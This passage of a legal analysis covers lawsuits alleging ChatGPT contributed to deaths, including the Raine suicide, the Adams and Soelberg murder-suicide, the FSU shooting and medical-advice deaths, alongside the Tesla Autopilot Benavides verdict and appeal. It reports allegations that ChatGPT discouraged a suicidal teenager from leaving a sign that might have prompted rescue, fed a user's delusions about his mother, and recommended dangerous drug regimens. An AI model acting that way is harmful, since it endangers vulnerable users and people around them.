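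OpenAI's internal safety records matter most to the negligence claims. The parents allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing. Their complaint relies on press reports that the company squeezed months of evaluation into a week, which discovery could confirm or refute.

They also rely on test results that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. Neither figure shows how often the model failed in ordinary use, and OpenAI published both after Adam's death. To win on failure to warn, the parents would still have to prove that OpenAI knew or could have known of the weakness earlier. For punitive damages, they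 would need clear and convincing proof that the company consciously disregarded the danger.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It later introduced parental controls. California generally does not let plaintiffs use precautions taken after an injury to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that they may use them in strict liability cases. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product therefore affects what evidence the jury could consider, as well as what the parents must prove.

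### Causation after a suicide

Under California law, a defendant's conduct is a cause in fact if it was a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's history bears on whether the harm would have happened anyway. His parents' own complaint supports some of that evidence, since it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history alone does not clear OpenAI, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse.

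The chat logs are the best evidence on both sides. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The totals alone are weak evidence, because a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Edelson PC says the system was more than 90 percent confident about only 23 of the flagged messages and gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of zero. These scores support the claim that the safeguards were defective, but they also make it harder to argue that an automatic stop would have worked on the final night, though a stop triggered by the earlier messages might have.

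One exchange is particularly damaging to OpenAI. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If jurors believe that his family would have seen the sign and acted, they could find that the reply deprived him of a chance of rescue. OpenAI would point out that ChatGPT told him to seek help at least 100 times.

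The parents face an older obstacle in the second part of causation, whether the link is close enough for the law to count. Courts long treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision killed himself about eight months later, and the US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death. Courts came to recognise exceptions:

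- The defendant's wrong produced a mental illness that left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. Section 455 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts has a version of this rule.
- The defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, usually because it had the person in its care, as a psychiatric hospital or a jail does.
- The defendant meant to cause serious distress. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court let a widow sue people who had allegedly hounded her husband with threats and accusations, even if he had known what he was doing.

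None of these clearly fits *Raine*. OpenAI will point to signs of planning as evidence that Adam could control his actions, it never had custody of him, and nobody has shown that it wished him harm. The parents have a better argument in the newer ALI approach. Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, a defendant is liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. If a chatbot is defective because it encourages suicidal users, suicide is such a harm. *Raine* also differs from *Scheffer* because ChatGPT allegedly took part in the conversation in which Adam decided to kill himself, while the railway in *Scheffer* was careless about collisions and had no part in the passenger's later decision.

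### Misuse and the terms of use

Misuse is a complete defence in California only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the real cause of the injury. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award under comparative fault. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen conversations about suicide, since it had written rules for them. Edelson PC also quotes Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

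The terms of use give OpenAI less protection than they appear to. California courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries, and minors can usually disown their contracts. OpenAI also cited a term against relying on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth, which has little to do with emotional dependence. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Bloomberg that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A jury could still treat the terms as a warning, or assign Adam some share of fault if the logs show that he deliberately got round a safeguard.

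### People who never used ChatGPT

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. About three weeks later Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. It alleges that the chatbot assured him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

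OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes lets a federal judge defer to a similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided the Meta advertising cases, refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that he doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions that led to Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged the self-harm that led to Soelberg's. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to either of them.

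Soelberg used ChatGPT, so his estate can rely on the duty that a manufacturer owes its customers. But Adams's estate is not suing over her own use of it, and the law does not ordinarily require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. California recognised an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did so. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and the state legislature later limited it to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. To use *Tarasoff*, Adams's estate would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's relationship with Soelberg was similar enough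 to that of a therapist and patient, and that OpenAI knew or should have known of a threat to her.

Her estate has two other routes. It can argue that OpenAI created the danger by designing a chatbot that reinforced delusions, rather than that the company failed to protect her from a danger someone else created. It can also rely on strict liability, which the California Supreme Court extended to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a defective car that veered into oncoming traffic. If ChatGPT is a product, the lack of any relationship between Adams and OpenAI matters much less. Her estate would still have to prove that her son's deliberate killing of her did not break the causal chain.

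In a Florida suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

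Florida's "zone of risk" rule, which Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, may help the plaintiff because it does not require a relationship between the parties. Florida also extends strict liability to bystanders, as its Supreme Court held in *West v. Caterpillar*. But in *Garcia* the foreseeable victim was a user whom the app allegedly harmed directly. A duty to everyone a user might attack would expose chatbot companies to claims from an enormous number of people, so the judge is likely to ask how specific the warning signs in the shooter's conversations were.

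OpenAI's argument about knowledge is weaker once somebody has warned it of a danger. On 9 April 2026 an anonymous woman sued, saying she feared an ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer, who also represents the Raines, said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. The order was an early protective measure and did not settle liability. But the case involves a known user and a named potential victim, so its facts are much closer to *Tarasoff* than those of a mass shooting.

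A duty to warn would also reduce users' privacy, since companies would have more reason to read conversations and report users. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

### The coordinated cases and the other suits

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated twelve suits from several California counties, including *Raine* and the Adams estate's case. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the Adams estate opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Murphy paused all the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, Focal News reported. He does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial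 date.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. By then, OpenAI had introduced the parental controls it announced after the Raine suit, so the case may also test its later safeguards.

Under coordination, one judge handles pretrial disputes and can decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for all the cases. Murphy designated California's First Appellate District to hear appeals. A published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout the state.

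Other plaintiffs are suing over medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The parents of 19-year-old Sam Nelson allege that it recommended a fatal combination of drugs, according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). The users in these cases apparently wanted to stay well, so OpenAI can't argue that a suicide broke the causal chain, though it can still argue that they should have asked a doctor.

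Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Some also include privacy claims over children's data. Under consumer-protection law, a state can typically win penalties or a court order by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death.

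The ALI's project is limited to physical harm, so it would cover only part of this litigation. It would cover the Raine, Adams, Soelberg and Florida State University cases, as well as the medical-advice suits over deaths and the pastor's embolism. It would not cover the states' deception and privacy claims, the Raines' claim under the Unfair Competition Law, or suits over purely financial losses. Epstein Becker Green describes one suit over financial losses, in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped someone without a lawyer abuse the legal process and interfere with a contract.

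Of the seven sets of plaintiffs who asked for their cases to be coordinated, four were suing over a relative's death and three over harm to themselves, which the petition describes in largely psychological terms. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits over mental health harms. The ALI's current principles would probably not help a user who developed delusions but suffered no physical injury, even if the user proved the same design defects as the Raines.

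## The Tesla Autopilot trials and the $243 million verdict

Juries have decided at least three cases about Autopilot, the Tesla software that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. Tesla won the first two, then lost *Benavides v. Tesla* in federal court in Miami on 1 August 2025. According to the defence law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a death.

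### The crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a mostly unlit two-lane road. He had switched on Autopilot, which held the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car kept steering itself. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection, where the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

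The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, described this evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The software checked drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the wheel, and it locked out drivers who ignored too many warnings. McGee had triggered 23 of these lockouts in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot.

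### The defects and the warnings

Bloom let the strict liability claims for design defect and failure to warn go to trial. She dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said, and a manufacturing-defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's software departed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects and said experts had not settled the question. Bloom called this argument "specious". Under her ruling, a person hurt by software that runs as its maker intended has to claim a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect.

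The plaintiffs alleged three design defects, which Tesla (2025) disputed again in its motion to overturn the verdict:

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Federal crash investigators had recommended limits in 2017, and Cadillac's Super Cruise had them | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only that Cadillac, a hands-free system, had such limits |
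| The car did too little to keep drivers attentive | McGee's 23 lockouts, and the existence of cameras that watch the driver | Only four cars had such cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| The car did not brake or sound an alarm | It had detected the Tahoe, and an expert said that a prompt response would have prevented the crash or slowed the car | The detection software only collected data and could not brake, and no 2019 car could have stopped |

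The first theory is the strongest, because Tesla told drivers in its manual not to use Autosteer on such roads. The braking theory is the weakest, because the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator.

On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was whether everyone knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a crash. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, although he also accepted that stopping at signs was his job.

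The messages on the car's display told drivers to pay attention but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom classed them as instructions. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, which would normally end a warning claim in Florida. But Tesla supplied the manual only on the touchscreen, where the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, said it was hard to find, so a jury could blame Tesla for McGee's failure to read it. OpenAI may face a similar argument if it relies on terms of use that few people open.

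### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, including $70 million for Angulo. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought its total to $242.57 million. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) gives a figure of $329 million, which includes McGee's share of the compensatory damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

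Florida usually caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". The parties disagree about whether the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages or only Tesla's share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages larger than the compensatory damages, because the Supreme Court has suggested that limit where compensatory damages are substantial.

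| Limit on punitive damages | Maximum | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full compensatory damages | $387 million | $242.57 million (the award stands) |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |

Bloom used the full $129 million and did not reduce the award. In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

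### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) was also filed on behalf of the American Tort Reform Association, a critic of the ALI, and of insurers and internet companies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, addressed only the punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

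Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He drove that road every week and had always braked for the stop sign himself. The plaintiffs answer that a driver's carelessness does not relieve a manufacturer of liability if the manufacturer could have foreseen it, and that Autopilot made drivers complacent. They can cite the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which later found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep their attention on the road.

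The plaintiffs' evidence on causation has a gap. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot, and drivers not using Autopilot have also run that stop sign. But the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, and an appeals court reads the evidence in favour of the side that won the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation compares the case to *Meador v. Apple* (2018), in which a federal appeals court refused to hold Apple liable for a crash by a driver distracted by an iPhone. The comparison is weak because Apple did not sell the iPhone as a product that steers a car.

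The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that were not standard and that ordinary buyers did not expect. Braking for objects outside the lane, for example, might make cars stop for hazards that do not exist. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, and that this would discourage companies from developing life-saving technology.

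Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the "state of the art" when the manufacturer made the product. The statute defines this by scientific and technical knowledge, so a feature can be within the state of the art even if few companies use it. Cadillac's system is good evidence that a carmaker could restrict driver assistance to suitable roads, but the plaintiffs have no such example for the braking theory. This gap matters because Tesla argues it is entitled to a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for any one of the theories that went to the jury.

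Tesla also wants a new trial because it claims that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). McGee said that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, and Tesla describes them as predictions about future cars. Bloom had explained before the trial that the statements could still be relevant, even if McGee had not heard them, because whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think. Some of the statements were also more specific than Tesla suggests. In September 2016 Musk said Tesla was confident that its radar would detect anything large or metallic and start braking. Jurors could reasonably take that as a description of a car built in 2019.

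Tesla similarly objects to evidence about other crashes and its handling of the data from McGee's car. It says the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested a cover-up to the jury even though Bloom had found that Tesla did not withhold or destroy data in bad faith.

The punitive damages are more vulnerable. Florida allows them in car-design cases only if the manufacturer showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider them because federal investigators had warned Tesla in 2017, another carmaker had solved the problem, and Tesla could have done the same. But in *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. It found that Autopilot was state-of-the-art and met industry standards, and that Tesla had warned drivers against misuse. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts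 on questions of state law.

Bloom distinguished *Banner* on the ground that its plaintiff was still seeking permission to plead punitive damages and had less evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that discovery in *Banner* was already complete. That weakens Bloom's point about timing, but not her point that the *Benavides* plaintiffs had better evidence of what Tesla knew and what other carmakers could do.

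Tesla's best argument may be about the cap on punitive damages. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), a jury awarded $300,000 in compensatory damages over a smoker's death and found the tobacco company 50 percent responsible. The Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the company's $150,000 share. The court was deciding whether the award was proportionate, which is not quite the same as interpreting the cap. Still, the Chamber points out that under Bloom's approach, a company 1 percent at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensatory damages but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

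### The other trials and settlements

Both of Tesla's earlier wins came in California state courts in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median on a city street while on Autopilot. She blamed Autopilot and the airbag, which had broken her jaw. In October a Riverside County jury found, by nine votes to three, no manufacturing defect in a Model 3 that had left a highway and hit a tree, killing Micah Lee. The plaintiffs, who included his two seriously injured passengers, argued that the car had steered itself off the road. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

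The *Benavides* plaintiffs had several advantages. Both victims were bystanders who had never agreed to use Autopilot, whereas Hsu was the driver. Neither side disputed that Autopilot was on. Unlike the Riverside plaintiffs, the *Benavides* plaintiffs did not need to prove that the car had malfunctioned, because they could argue that Tesla should have designed it differently. Marketing also played a larger part. The Riverside judge had reportedly excluded some of Musk's statements about Autopilot before trial.

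Tesla has settled other cases shortly before trial. In April 2024 it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Model X hit a highway barrier. In September 2026 it settled a case over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway while on Autopilot. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. In May 2025 the federal judge in that case, Vince Chhabria, had allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed and considered the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. A buyer who believed Tesla's marketing can bring that kind of claim, but a bystander like Angulo can only use the marketing as evidence for other claims. The same report mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's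 more advanced system.

No later Autopilot case appears to have reached a verdict. A pending suit in Texas resembles *Benavides*. A Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In *Benavides*, McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way, so the Texas family will find it harder to argue that Autopilot was still partly in control.

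### Dividing fault between a user and a maker

The *Benavides* jury divided fault between a careless user and the company whose system had encouraged him to rely on it, which no jury has yet done in a chatbot case. McGee had ignored warnings, bypassed a safeguard and admitted that the driving was his responsibility, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. A jury could treat OpenAI's misuse defence the same way, especially if OpenAI's records show that it knew about the misuse.

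The same percentages would affect an injured user differently. Benavides Leon and Angulo were not at fault, so McGee's carelessness reduced only the amount they could collect from Tesla. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, and a jury had assigned him 67 percent of the fault, he could have recovered a third of his damages under Florida law as it stood in 2019. In 2023 Florida joined the states that bar recovery by anyone mostly at fault, so today he would get nothing. California has no such bar, so a user there, or the family of one who died, could still recover the company's one-third share of the damages.

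Courts may not divide damages this way in cases about deliberate violence. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a shop's car park sued the businesses responsible for security there. The Florida Supreme Court held that they could not reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. If that rule applies to the Florida State University shooting, and a jury finds OpenAI liable, the company could owe the full compensatory damages.
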